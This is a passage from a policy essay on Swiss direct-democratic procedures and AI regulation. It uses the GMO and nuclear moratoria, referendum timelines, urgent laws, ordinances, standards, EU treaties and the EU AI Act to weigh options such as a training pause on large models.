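The evidence on health was more limited. The scientists reviewed over 1,000 published studies but did no health research of their own. Greenpeace objected that those studies were too short to reveal long-term effects and that industry had often paid for them, according to TagesWoche's *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians*.

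The ban remained in place despite this. In February 2012, six months before the results came out, the farmer and National Council member Markus Ritter had proposed extending it to 2017, and 121 of the chamber's 200 members backed the motion. The Swiss Farmers' Union then cited the finding on low profits as a reason to keep the ban.

The government used the research to draft rules for growing genetically modified and unmodified crops alongside each other. It hoped to allow modified crops from 2018, and later proposed limiting them to special zones. Parliament clearly rejected the zones in 2017, extended the ban, and removed the requirement that the government write coexistence rules.

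Keeping the ban can make sense for farmers even if modified crops are safe, provided the crops are barely profitable and customers pay more for food without them. Politicians who extended the ban were therefore not simply ignoring science. When the government consulted on the fourth extension, several research organisations took no position, saying the decision did not rest on scientific criteria. Research during an AI pause could likewise fail to settle whether to end the pause, unless lawmakers said beforehand which findings would lead them to lift it.

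### Crops that inspectors cannot identify

The technology changed during the moratorium. In 2005, genetic engineering usually meant inserting genes from another species, which a laboratory can detect. With newer tools such as CRISPR, breeders can make small changes to a plant's own genes that standard tests cannot distinguish from natural mutations. The government decided that these plants still count as genetically modified, so the ban now covers techniques that hardly anyone had in mind when voting on it.

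In 2021 the two chambers disagreed over whether the ban should keep covering such plants. They agreed to extend it for all modified plants and told the government to draft separate, risk-based rules by mid-2024. The government later told parliament's committees it would miss that deadline, and parliament began work on another extension. In March 2025 the National Council voted for the extension by 153 to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025).

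The draft Breeding Technologies Act went out to consultation in April 2025. It would allow plants bred with new genomic techniques if they contain no foreign genes and offer added value for farming, the environment or consumers. All would need an environmental risk assessment, and the products would have to be recognisable to shoppers. The EU went further in June 2026. It will treat plants with limited changes like conventional ones, without a risk assessment, and require labels only on seeds and other planting material, according to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*.

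The Swiss draft has little support. scienceindustries' *Following the adoption of EU rules on new breeding methods* (2026) argues that the draft would make the techniques much harder to use. Experts on the federal biosafety commission, EFBS, want Switzerland to follow the EU and fear that the draft would bring no relief in practice. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei rejects it for the opposite reason, that it would weaken the precautionary principle and consumer choice.

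The EU's decision also makes the existing ban harder to enforce. Selling undeclared modified food is illegal in Switzerland, but EU producers will no longer have to label much of it, and inspectors often can't detect it. Ueli Schmezer, a National Council member on the board of an association for GMO-free food, wants the government to develop tests and check imports everywhere (Schuller, 2026, in *Gentech*).

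The association also launched an initiative, which the Federal Chancellery declared a failure in June 2026 because it had about 96,200 of the required 100,000 valid signatures. The committee maintains that communes had certified at least 5,000 more and has filed a criminal complaint to find out where they went, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*.

### Which bans voters accepted

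| Year | Proposal | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | No further nuclear plants, without an end date | 45.0% |
| 1990 | No new nuclear plants for ten years | **54.5%** |
| 1990 | Exit from nuclear power | 47.1% |
| 1998 | Broad ban on genetic engineering | 33.3% |
| 2003 | Ten more years without new plants, votes on old ones | 41.6% |
| 2003 | Exit from nuclear power | 33.7% |
| 2005 | No modified crops or farm animals for five years | **55.7%** |
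| 2016 | Closure of reactors after 45 years | 45.8% |
| 2017 | Energy Act with an open-ended ban on new plants | **58.2%** |

Of the eight initiatives in the table, voters accepted only the two that asked for a limited pause and nothing else. That is a better record than that of initiatives overall, of which roughly one in nine succeeds, but two successes are not many to generalise from.

The votes of 1990 and 2003 allow a better comparison, because each time voters decided on a pause and an exit on the same day. The pause won 7.4 percentage points more support than the exit in 1990 and 7.9 more in 2003. Asking for less therefore seems to win votes, but the pause still failed in 2003. Accidents and the political mood matter too. The 1990 moratorium vote came four years after Chernobyl, and support for both kinds of proposal was about 13 points lower in 2003.

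The length of a ban may also matter less than what people would have to give up. In 1990 nobody was about to build a reactor, and in 2005 no Swiss farmer was growing modified crops commercially. The open-ended ban of 2017 also covered something nobody was doing. But the 1998 initiative would have stopped research under way, and the 2016 initiative would have closed working power stations. If this pattern holds, voters would probably reject a ban on chatbots that millions of people already use, but might accept a pause on something that hardly happens in Switzerland.

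### A five-year pause on training large AI models

Hardly anyone trains the largest AI models in Switzerland. Suppose an initiative proposed this text: "For five years, nobody may train an AI model in Switzerland using more than 10²⁵ computing operations." The limit applies to the total arithmetic done during training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above the same threshold poses systemic risks.

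Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of text fragments it learns from. Apertus, a language model that Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion fragments. By this estimate, its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would have been legal, but a successor twice the size trained on the same text would be illegal. Alps, the supercomputer in Lugano used to train Apertus, has more than 10,000 AI chips and could reach the threshold in roughly a month if used for nothing else.

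This text would be harder to apply than the one on reactors. Training runs need no licence that the authorities could refuse, so somebody would have to find out how much computing a run had used, and parliament would have to pass a law before a court could fine anyone. The supercomputing centre is public and would presumably comply without the threat of a fine. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Zurich, and their engineers there can start a training run on computers in another country. The text would have to specify whether that counts as training in Switzerland.

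A reactor or a field of maize has to be somewhere, but only some parts of AI do:

| Part of AI | How a Swiss pause could stop it | What it would miss or hit by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | No building permits above a set power demand | Would also stop ordinary cloud storage; companies could build abroad |
| Training on Swiss computers | A duty on the few operators with enough chips | The same training run in another country |
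| Use by public authorities | A ban on buying or using certain systems | Officials who use a chatbot on their own phones |
| Foreign models used over the internet | No site or permit to act on | Nearly all current use of the most capable models |
| Models that people have already downloaded | Almost nothing | Copies on private computers |

A pause on data centres would come closest to the 1990 nuclear moratorium, since the authorities could stop issuing permits. Some American communities have already voted on data centre projects. But a pause would be a crude way to control AI, because the same building can be used to store hospital records or train a language model.

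A training pause would also differ from the crop moratorium, which banned farmers from growing modified plants commercially but let Swiss scientists keep studying them. The pause would stop Swiss scientists from developing large models, while everyone in the country could still use foreign ones.

### The case for a pause and the case against

The best argument for a training pause now is that no company would have to close a plant or withdraw a product. If somebody first spent billions of francs on a Swiss training centre, its owners and employees would fight any later limit, as reactor operators fought the 2016 initiative. A pause would also give parliament time to write rules, and Swiss negotiators could cite a popular vote when asking other countries for similar limits.

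Those countries would have little reason to follow, however, because Switzerland has little large-model training to give up. If the danger comes from the most capable models, a Swiss pause would barely reduce it, since companies train those models elsewhere. The pause would mainly hurt the public successor to Apertus, so a Swiss hospital that wanted a large model from a public institution instead of a foreign company would have fewer options.

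The threshold would also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can get more out of the same amount of computing, so a model under the limit in the fifth year could be more capable than one that exceeded it in the first. Changing the number would take another constitutional vote unless the text let the government adjust it by ordinance. NFP 59's advice on plants also applies here. A rule about what the finished model can do would address the risk more directly than a limit on the computing used to make it, but it would be much harder to fit into one sentence.

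Opponents of an AI pause would surely bring up the crop moratorium, which by the end of 2030 will have lasted five times as long as voters were told it would. An AI pause would not necessarily be extended in the same way. The Farmers' Union, which represents the people who could have grown modified crops, wanted the ban extended because food without genetic engineering sells well. Universities and technology companies, by contrast, would push for an AI pause to end on time. The nuclear moratorium, which electricity companies had opposed, did end on time. But a pause can also make it easier to delay new rules. During the crop ban, farming carried on as before whenever the government or parliament failed to agree on them.

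On balance, the case against a training pause is stronger as long as Switzerland acts alone. A pause would make more sense as part of an agreement with the countries where companies train the largest models, because companies could otherwise avoid the agreement's limits by using Swiss data centres.

A pause on public-sector use makes more sense if Switzerland acts alone. An initiative could ban federal, cantonal and communal authorities from using face recognition in public places for five years. The ban would bind the authorities directly, wherever the software came from, and parliament would not need to create a permit system first. Private companies could still use the same software.

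## How long the procedures take

An initiative to ban face recognition by the authorities for five years could itself take about five years to reach the ballot. A referendum on a law is much quicker because parliament has already drafted and passed the law. Whether either comes in time depends on the rule's purpose. A duty to inform job applicants would still be useful if it took effect in 2030, but a rule on testing new AI models before release would not cover models that companies released while parliament was debating it.

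### A calendar for the AI legislation

Swiss laws passed between December 1995 and spring 2007 spent an average of 435 days, or a little over 14 months, in parliament, from the arrival of the bill to the final vote (Burri 2007, *Statistik über die Erlasse der Bundesversammlung*). This average counts small amendments the same as new acts. Parliament once changed a tax law in 11 days, while a law to unify social insurance took 15 years from a member's first proposal. The e-ID law that voters accepted in 2025 took 13 months, so the average still seems a fair guide.

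| Step | Basis for the date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses its approach | Done | February 2025 |
| Consultation on the draft | Announced; normally at least three months | Spring and summer 2027 |
| Bill goes to parliament | Assumes a year to revise the draft | Summer 2028 |
| Final vote in parliament | 435 days | Autumn 2029 |
| Signatures due | 100 days after publication | Early 2030 |
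| Popular vote | At least four months' notice | Probably September 2030 |

The notice period rules out a vote before late spring 2030. September is more likely, since the popular vote on the e-ID came nine months after parliament's final vote, and the one on the arms export law came eleven months after.

If nobody collected enough signatures, the legislation could take effect in the first half of 2030, so a referendum would delay it by perhaps half a year. By September 2030, more than five and a half years would have passed since the government chose its approach. The referendum would account for only the last year of that time, including the 100 days that even an unchallenged law has to wait. Abolishing the referendum would therefore do little to speed up Swiss AI legislation.

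A law can take years to come into force after voters approve it. Parliament passed the Epidemics Act in September 2012 and voters accepted it a year later, but it took effect only in January 2016, according to the parliamentary library's review *Die 51. Legislaturperiode* (2023).

### A calendar for the Internet Initiative

An initiative takes longer because the vote comes before the lawmaking. The Federal Chancellery announced the Internet Initiative on 2 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Popular Initiative for Protection of Fundamental Rights and Democracy*, and the committee has until 3 September 2027 to submit its signatures. It plans to submit them on 16 December 2026, which would start the next deadlines more than eight months early.

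Parlamentsbibliothek's *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025) sets out the deadlines for popular initiatives. The government has a year from submission to send parliament its position, or 18 months if it drafts a counter-proposal. Parliament must decide within 30 months of submission, but can take another year once either chamber has approved a counter-proposal. The vote must follow within ten months of parliament's decision. This period is six months longer if it begins shortly before a National Council election.

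| Latest date for | Submitted December 2026, no counter-proposal | Submitted December 2026, counter-proposal | Submitted September 2027, no counter-proposal | Submitted September 2027, counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's position | December 2027 | June 2028 | September 2028 | March 2029 |
| Parliament's decision | June 2029 | June 2030 | March 2030 | March 2031 |
| Popular vote | April 2030 | April 2031 | January 2031 | July 2032 |

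The last date includes the extra six months because of the election in October 2031. The authorities could move faster, but they rarely do. In Burri's data, parliament spent an average of 572 days on an initiative. With the government's year, the total is about 31 months, roughly the whole period allowed today.

Voters could thus accept Article 93a in 2030 and still have to wait for the implementing law. The vote might instead take place in late 2029, and the government might base its bill on the platform law it has already consulted on. If that bill reached parliament in mid-2030, took 14 months to pass and faced no referendum, the duties could bind providers from 2032.

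At the other extreme, the vote takes place in July 2032 and parliament needs 34 months for the implementing law, as it did for the immigration article. A referendum then moves the decision into 2036, and the duties apply from 2037 if voters accept the law. Since the committee already has its signatures, a date in the first half of the 2030s is more likely.

An indirect counter-proposal could bind companies sooner, because it is already written as a law. Parliament can publish it immediately after the final vote, which starts the 100-day referendum period, or hold it back until the sponsors withdraw the initiative or voters reject it. Holding it back puts pressure on the sponsors to withdraw, but can delay the law by most of a year if they don't.

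### The pace of AI

In 2026 the leading AI companies released new top models every few months. At one every three months, about 14 would appear between the start of the Swiss consultation and a vote in September 2030. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He points out that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. If there is a counter-proposal, the Internet Initiative could take more than four years just to get from submission to a vote.

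In November 2026, an proposal from within the AI industry, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. According to Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it in research on its successors. Even 90 days is shorter than the 100 days allowed for collecting referendum signatures. If citizens could demand a referendum on whether a company may use a particular model in this way, the company could start using it before they handed in the signatures.

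But voters wouldn't have to decide about each model. They could accept one law that imposes the wait on all models, and it would then apply to new models as quickly as companies developed them. Passing such a law would be slow, however. If AI systems that can replace the best human researchers arrive before 2030, neither of the two Swiss timetables will have led to binding rules by then.

Short waits would not leave enough time for a vote either. In the forecasting model that Gould and Bostock used, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days. The delay is short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A Swiss referendum needs at least 100 days for signatures and four months' notice, more than 220 days in all.

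Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate. An initiative could not start a slowdown quickly, but it could be completed during one that long, and voters could help decide how the slowdown should end.

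Companies can adopt a voluntary limit immediately, without waiting for a legislature, but they can also drop it immediately. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short.

### How urgent laws work

Article 165 of the constitution lets parliament bring a law into force before any popular vote on it. A majority of each chamber's full membership (101 votes in the National Council and 24 in the Council of States) must declare the law urgent. The law takes effect the same day or within days, and it must have an end date.

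Citizens cannot call a referendum on an urgent law that lasts a year or less. If it lasts longer, they can collect signatures against it as usual. If they collect enough, the law lapses a year after parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then, so the government cannot keep it in force longer by delaying the vote. An urgent law that has no basis in the constitution needs the approval of voters and cantons within a year, even if nobody collects signatures. Parliament may not renew an urgent law that voters have rejected.

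These limits date from September 1949, when voters accepted the initiative to restore direct democracy. Before that, parliament could exempt a measure from a referendum by declaring it urgent.

Parliament passed 14 urgent laws in the three four-year terms before 2019, then 22 in the next term. Twenty of them responded to the pandemic or the energy crisis, according to Parlamentsbibliothek. Burri found that urgent laws took 147 days in parliament on average, about a third of the usual time. The government submitted the Covid-19 Act on 12 August 2020, parliament passed it on 25 September, and it came into force the next day. The consultation on the act had lasted three weeks instead of three months, and several other pandemic laws had no consultation at all.

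One of these laws covered SwissCovid, a phone app that warned users who had been near an infected person. Parliament asked for a legal basis in spring 2020, while the government was preparing the app. It passed the law on 19 June, and the law came into force six days later and was due to expire in June 2022. Opponents failed to force a referendum. The legislation planned for AI is much broader than the rules for a single app, but the case shows that parliament can regulate a new technology within weeks when the law covers a specific product.

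### Three votes on the Covid-19 Act

The Covid-19 Act specified which additional measures the government could take against the pandemic and how it should cushion the economic damage. Opponents forced three votes on the act or later changes to it.

| Vote | Yes | Passed by parliament | Situation on voting day | End date after a no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2021 | 60.2% | 25 September 2020 | In force for almost nine months and already amended twice | 25 September 2021 |
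| 28 November 2021 | 62% | 19 March 2021 | Covid certificates in use for over five months | 19 March 2022 |
| 18 June 2023 | 61.9% | 16 December 2022 | Most financial aid and domestic certificate checks had ended | Mid-December 2023 |

The main provisions were still in force in June 2021, so a no vote would have removed the legal basis for much of the financial support from late September. Nobody would have had to return money already paid, and many restrictions on daily life would have stayed in place because they were based on the Epidemics Act.

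The second vote was about amendments that included the Covid certificate, which showed that somebody was vaccinated, had recovered or had tested negative. Switzerland had begun issuing certificates on 7 June (The Local, *Swiss voters back Covid pass law*, 2021). A no vote would not have removed their legal basis until March 2022. It would also have affected guarantees for organisers of large events and extra unemployment benefits, but little was expected to change in practice (The Local, *What's at stake in Switzerland's Covid referendum on November 28th?*, 2021). Some of the amendments were due to expire on 31 December 2021, before a no vote could have ended them. The government dropped the certificate requirement for restaurants in February 2022, a month before a no vote would have taken effect.

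By the June 2023 vote, even less was left to decide. Parliament had extended a few provisions until the end of June 2024. These provisions allowed the import of certain medicines not yet authorised in Switzerland, certificates for travel abroad, and protection for vulnerable employees, according to the Federal Council's *COVID-19 Act*. The SwissCovid app was switched off but could have been reactivated. A no vote would have ended all this about six months early.

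Voters never rejected the act, so these votes provide no evidence of what happens when an urgent law suddenly lapses. The only other urgent law that went to a vote between the end of 2007 and 2023 also passed. People may hesitate to remove rules they have already adapted to, or most may have agreed with the measures. Support for the act was close to 60% each time, which is consistent with either explanation.

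The timing let voters judge the Covid certificate after months of using it, which an ordinary referendum does not allow. In the e-ID referendum, for example, voters had to judge an app that did not yet exist. But they had no say on the certificate during the months when it mattered most.

### The case for delay

In March 2000, 70% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative "for an acceleration of direct democracy". Karl Schweri, head of the discount chain Denner, had launched it in 1997. The campaign collected enough signatures in four months, many through paid collectors, according to the yearbook Année Politique Suisse. The proposal would have required a vote on every fully drafted initiative within 12 months of submission. The text printed by Swissvotes allowed up to another year for a counter-proposal, but only if most of the initiative's committee agreed.

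Under Schweri's rule, the Internet Initiative would go to a vote by December 2027 instead of April 2030. But the government would have only months to analyse it, and parliament could hardly write a careful counter-proposal unless the sponsors granted the extra year. The glacier initiative led to a climate law because parliament had time to negotiate one.

Delay also gives people time to learn what a proposal would do. An initiative launched the week after an AI system caused a serious accident might ban the wrong thing. Four years later, investigators would know what had gone wrong, and other countries might have tried several remedies. A rule that has survived consultation, both chambers of parliament and a possible vote is also less likely to change after the next election, which matters to a company that must redesign its products to comply.

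The strength of this defence depends on the kind of harm. Suppose recruitment software unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants a year and a law would prevent it. Three years of consultation and debate would leave 3,000 people unprotected, but the law would still help later applicants, and a better draft may help more of them. But if a company publishes a model that helps amateurs attack hospital computers, people can download it. A law passed three years later may stop the next model, but it cannot remove the copies people already have.

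Delay can also make a careful draft obsolete, as deepfakes have partly done to the e-ID law. More consultation might not have helped, because respondents could not have tested the law against fakes that did not yet exist.

### Urgent laws and expiry dates for AI

The urgent procedure would suit a narrow restriction on AI better than a whole AI act. If a new model turned out to help people break into hospital systems, parliament could require Swiss hosting companies to stop offering it starting the next day. If voters rejected the ban, it would end within a year. The companies would have lost some business, but they could offer the model again.

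An urgent law that permits something is harder to undo than one that bans it. Parliament might urgently allow the police to use face recognition during a large summit and let the permission run for two years. If voters rejected the law eleven months later, the police would already have scanned the crowds. A later vote is therefore a much better check on urgent bans than on urgent permissions, unless the law also requires the authorities to delete what they have collected.

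Parliament would also have to agree that the matter could not wait. That was easy in 2020, when Covid cases were rising every day. AI risks seldom have such a clear starting point, and members who dislike regulation could argue for another study. A majority that treated everything as urgent would be just as troubling, because it could skip most of the consultation each time.

An expiry date could be useful in an ordinary AI law too. It would force parliament to review the rules once the technology had changed, and opponents could demand a referendum on the renewal. But it would also make it easier for companies to get weaker rules. If the law expired after five years, they would only need to prevent a majority for renewing it, rather than persuade parliament to amend it, and the old, looser rules would return.

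Five years is also short by Swiss standards. On the calendar above, the AI legislation takes almost three and a half years to get from the start of consultation to a popular vote. The government would therefore have to put a thoroughly revised law out for consultation about 19 months after the expiring one took effect, with little experience to learn from. Simple extensions are quicker, which may be one reason parliament has extended the ban on genetically modified crops five times without agreeing on a replacement.

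Parliament could use both procedures at once, passing a narrow urgent law with a four-year limit while starting work on an ordinary one. Citizens could force a vote on the urgent law within its first year. If consultation on the ordinary law began immediately, the four years would leave just enough time to debate it and hold a possible referendum.

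## AI rules that no popular vote reaches

Swiss voters can reject an AI act, but many of the decisions that determine how AI affects them will never be part of one. Ministries write ordinances, private bodies write technical standards, and AI companies choose what to release. An initiative can affect more of these decisions than an optional referendum, because a constitutional article overrides ordinances and can forbid government purchases. But it needs a majority of both voters and cantons to pass, and it has little power over companies abroad.

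### What parliament can leave to an ordinance

Article 164 of the constitution limits what parliament may hand over to the government. "All significant provisions that establish binding legal rules" belong in a federal act, according to the English text in droit-bilingue.ch's *Costituzione federale*. These include the basic rules on people's rights and duties, restrictions of constitutional rights, taxes and how federal authorities work. Parliament may delegate the rest unless the constitution forbids it.

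"Significant" leaves room for argument. In the imaginary act on software that ranks job applicants, parliament and the government would probably divide the work like this:

| Part of the act | In the act | In the ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform | Employers must tell applicants | When, and in what form |
| Definition | Systems that rank or score applicants automatically | Whether a simple keyword filter counts |
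| Threshold | Small employers may be exempt | How small, or how low the risk must be |
| Testing | Employers must have the system checked for discrimination | The test method and how often to repeat it |
| High-risk uses | Uses with serious effects on people's lives | The list, such as hiring, credit and insurance |
| Penalties | The maximum fine | Hardly anything |

The threshold could matter more than anything else in the table. More than 99% of Swiss companies have fewer than 250 employees, and these smaller companies employ about two thirds of the workforce. If the government exempted them all, the duty would apply to under 1% of companies and protect applicants for roughly a third of jobs. Voters who had accepted the act believing it covered nearly every employer could not force a vote on the exemption.

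Parliament can prevent this by writing the number into the act. It did so in the Data Protection Act, which requires companies to keep records of how they process personal data. The government must exempt companies with fewer than 250 employees if their processing poses little risk, but the act lets the government decide what counts as little risk.

Delegation also lets the government respond quickly to new technology. If a new kind of recruitment software appears, the government can add it to an ordinance within months, while amending the act would take over a year in parliament and perhaps require a popular vote. Opponents of a bad ordinance can object during consultation, as the digital industry did with the surveillance rules in 2025, or persuade parliament to move the disputed point into the act. They can also go to court in a concrete case, where judges can refuse to apply an ordinance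 that goes beyond the delegation, although Article 190 prevents them from striking down the delegation itself.

The most useful safeguard for voters is seeing the draft ordinance before they vote on the act, as they could with the electronic identity. The government can still change the ordinance afterwards.

### Standards written by private bodies

An ordinance may rely on technical standards. The Swiss Association for Standardization, a private body, takes part in the European and international committees that write them. Companies send many of the experts on these committees, and readers often have to buy the finished standards.

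A standard can contain a political choice that looks like a technical detail. Suppose an act says only that systems for ranking job applicants must not discriminate. One such system recommends 30 of 100 male applicants for an interview and 25 of 100 equally qualified women, so the women's rate is 83% of the men's. The system passes if the standard requires at least 80% and fails if it requires at least 90%.

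If an ordinance names a particular edition of a standard, the government has at least seen what it is adopting. If the ordinance refers to the standard "as amended", the committee that writes the standard can later change what Swiss employers must do without federal approval. Lawyers generally consider the second method doubtful for important rules because it hands lawmaking to a private body.

Standards can also take the place of legislation. They are among the voluntary measures the Federal Council is considering to implement the AI convention.

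### Which treaties go to a vote

Treaties can bind Switzerland too, and the constitution's rules for putting them to a vote depend on their content. Article 140 requires a vote with a double majority for Switzerland to join an organisation for collective security, such as NATO, or a supranational community, such as the EU. Article 141 allows an optional referendum on three other kinds of treaty: those with no time limit and no right of withdrawal, those by which Switzerland joins an international organisation, and those that contain important legal rules or need new federal laws to carry them out.

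The government can conclude minor treaties alone. According to Omnilex's *Government and Administration Organisation Act*, a treaty is not minor if it meets the conditions for an optional referendum, or if it costs more than five million francs as a one-off or two million a year. An agreement with Japan to exchange reports on AI accidents could therefore take effect without a popular or parliamentary vote, as long as it stayed within those cost limits and needed no new law.

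The Council of Europe's AI convention falls under Article 141 because Switzerland must change its laws to carry it out. It does not meet the conditions for a double majority. Switzerland would not be joining a supranational community, and it could withdraw at three months' notice.

The convention contains no specific prohibitions and requires states to assess whether they need any, according to *Swiss AI regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Homburger. Voters could therefore approve the convention and get either a strict Swiss law or a mild one.

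### The EU package and rules that do not exist yet

A treaty can also commit a country to rules that nobody has written yet. The main constitutional dispute over Switzerland's new agreements with the EU, known as Bilaterals III, is about this kind of commitment. The two sides signed the remaining agreements on 2 March 2026, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *Consultation Swiss-EU package*. In the fields the agreements cover, Switzerland would keep adapting its rules to new EU law, a process called dynamic alignment.

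Switzerland would still have to consent to each new EU act. The Swiss Federal Council's *'Constitutional amendment concerning Bilaterals III' parliamentary initiative* (2026) makes this point about free movement of people. If an EU act required a change to a Swiss law, parliament would have to pass the change, and opponents could force a referendum on it by collecting 50,000 signatures. But if Switzerland refused, the EU could take compensatory measures, and an arbitration tribunal could check whether they were proportionate.

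The popular veto would therefore survive, but the threat of an EU response could lead voters to accept rules they would otherwise reject. On the scale of strictness used earlier, the existing rules are at 2 and the middle voter wants 5. A new EU rule at 9 would normally fail, because it is 4 points from what the middle voter wants and the existing rules are only 3 points away. If the EU's response to a no vote would hurt the middle voter as much as another 2 points of distance, keeping the existing rules would be as bad as being 5 points away, and the rule at 9 would pass.

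Switzerland already has experience with a harsher version. It belongs to the Schengen area, in which people cross borders without routine passport checks. If it fails to adopt a relevant new Schengen rule, its membership ends automatically after a certain period. Opponents have forced votes on three such rules:

| Year | Subject | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Passports with fingerprints on a chip | 50.1% |
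| 2019 | Stricter gun law | 63.7% |
| 2022 | More money for the EU border agency Frontex | 71.5% |

Voters accepted all three. Supporters warned each time that rejection could end Switzerland's Schengen membership, though many voters may also have liked the rules. The passport vote came within about 5,500 votes of failing, so the threat doesn't guarantee approval.

The package leaves out the AI Act but covers an older agreement under which Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's product tests. EU requirements for AI inside machines or medical devices could reach Switzerland through that agreement.

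### Simple or double majority

Parliament has not agreed on how the Swiss should vote on the EU package. The government wants an optional referendum, which needs only a majority of voters. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis acknowledged that tactics played a part in this choice, since the deal might fail to win a majority of the cantons, according to Le News' *Swiss government favours simple majority vote on EU deal* (2025). The government also had legal arguments, and in its consultation 15 of the 26 cantons and five of the seven parties in parliament preferred the optional referendum.

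The Council of States disagreed and voted 23 to 17 in September 2026 for a mandatory referendum (Corriere del Ticino, *Referendum obbligatorio per i Bilaterali III*, 2026). It backed a provision in the legislation and a separate constitutional amendment (Le News, *Switzerland's upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal*, 2026). In the National Council, one committee recommended a mandatory referendum by 14 votes to 11, and another recommended an optional one by 15 to 10 (Le News, *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote*, 2026). The National Council has set aside six days for the package in the session that ends on 18 December.

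The choice of procedure also affects the domestic laws that implement the treaties. The Council of States committee behind the constitutional amendment wanted to exclude a referendum on these laws. The Swiss Federal Council prefers the optional procedure partly because it links the laws to the treaties without excluding such a vote. A stricter approval requirement for a treaty can therefore come with fewer chances to challenge the details of its implementation.

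The Compass Initiative would also settle the question for future treaties by requiring voters and cantons to approve all treaties that contain important legal provisions (Flückiger, *Sélection d'article sur la politique suisse*, 2025). The billionaire founders of the investment firm Partners Group back it. The government confirmed more than 111,000 signatures in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Swiss Buyout Titans Make Progress in Bid to Prevent EU Deal*, 2025).

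The initiative's sponsors argue that dynamic alignment would amount to "passive EU membership" (Swissinfo, *Swiss-EU treaties*). They want their initiative put to a vote before the package. The government recommends rejecting it because it considers the wording on adopting foreign law so unclear that it would create serious legal uncertainty. *Swiss government urges parliament to reject initiative opposing EU deal* (Graham, 2026) reported in August that the authorities had not yet set a date. In 2012, voters clearly rejected a broader initiative on treaties, which would also have required a double majority for expensive ones.

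If voters accept the Compass Initiative before Switzerland ratifies the AI convention, the convention could need a double majority of voters and cantons, provided that its provisions count as important. If 53% of voters supported the convention but it won only 10 of the 23 cantonal votes, it would pass under today's rules but fail under the initiative's. People who want stronger AI rules therefore have reason to be wary of the initiative, even though its supporters present it as making Switzerland more democratic.

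Requiring a double majority also does little for voters once a treaty is in force. It makes Switzerland less likely to accept dynamic alignment, but it would not reduce the consequences of later rejecting an EU rule. The Swiss Federal Council proposes to involve people earlier, by making relevant EU documents accessible in Switzerland while EU institutions are still shaping the law and by alerting the organisations that usually take part in consultations. That gives lobbies and cantons a better chance to influence a rule, but hardly helps individual voters.

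### EU rules for Swiss companies

The EU's AI Act already binds many Swiss companies without any treaty. It applies to providers anywhere that place an AI system on the EU market, and to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. A Zurich company must therefore comply if it sells its ranking software in Munich, or if it runs the software in Zurich and sends the ranked list to a client in Munich.

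Some of the duties already apply, and the EU has postponed others:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
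| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts |

The EU delayed the last two steps partly because private committees had not finished the technical standards that companies need, so the committees influenced when the rules take effect.

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, Swiss exporters will have to show that it meets EU requirements through a conformity assessment (Mondaq's *Switzerland sets its course on AI legislation*). Providers of recruitment software can usually carry out this assessment themselves. If Swiss voters vote on Swiss AI legislation in September 2030, exporters of recruitment software will have been following the EU's rules for almost three years.

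A no vote on a Swiss AI law would change little for Swiss companies that also sell in the EU. They would probably sell the same product in both markets, since maintaining a second version costs money. The vote would matter more for companies that sell only in Switzerland, for Swiss employers and authorities that use AI, and for any rule that went beyond the EU's. Swiss voters have no say in the EU's AI Act, although it may protect them more than a mild Swiss law would.

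### Models from abroad

Swiss law can also reach foreign companies, but it is harder to enforce against them. The Data Protection Act applies to events abroad that have effects in Switzerland. It also requires some foreign companies that process a lot of sensitive data about people in Switzerland to name a representative there. An AI act could require the same of foreign chatbot providers and forbid Swiss companies from using systems that fail certain tests.

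Online gambling shows how much such a law can achieve. In June 2018, 72.9% of voters accepted a Gambling Act that requires Swiss internet providers to block foreign gambling sites without a Swiss licence. Opponents had challenged the Act because of this requirement. The law put the duty on internet providers because the foreign casinos had no Swiss licence to revoke. Gamblers with some technical skill can still get round the blocks.

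Parliament could block a chatbot's website in the same way, but this would be far more disruptive if hospitals and companies relied on the service. Parliament also could not dictate how a developer in California trains a model or when the developer releases one there. Switzerland could require safety tests for access to its market, but with only about nine million inhabitants, it risks companies staying away.

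### Releases and purchases

Nobody can call a referendum on a company's decision to release a model, because it is not a federal act. Voters can only influence the law that permits, forbids or sets conditions for releases. They usually cannot call a referendum on a federal office's purchase of an AI system either. Parliament approves the federal budget, but Switzerland has no referendum on federal spending.

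Parliament sometimes allows a vote on a purchase anyway. In September 2020, 50.1% of voters approved up to six billion francs for new fighter jets, after parliament had put the plan into a decree open to a referendum. The decree did not name an aircraft, and voters had no second vote when the government chose the American F-35 nine months later.

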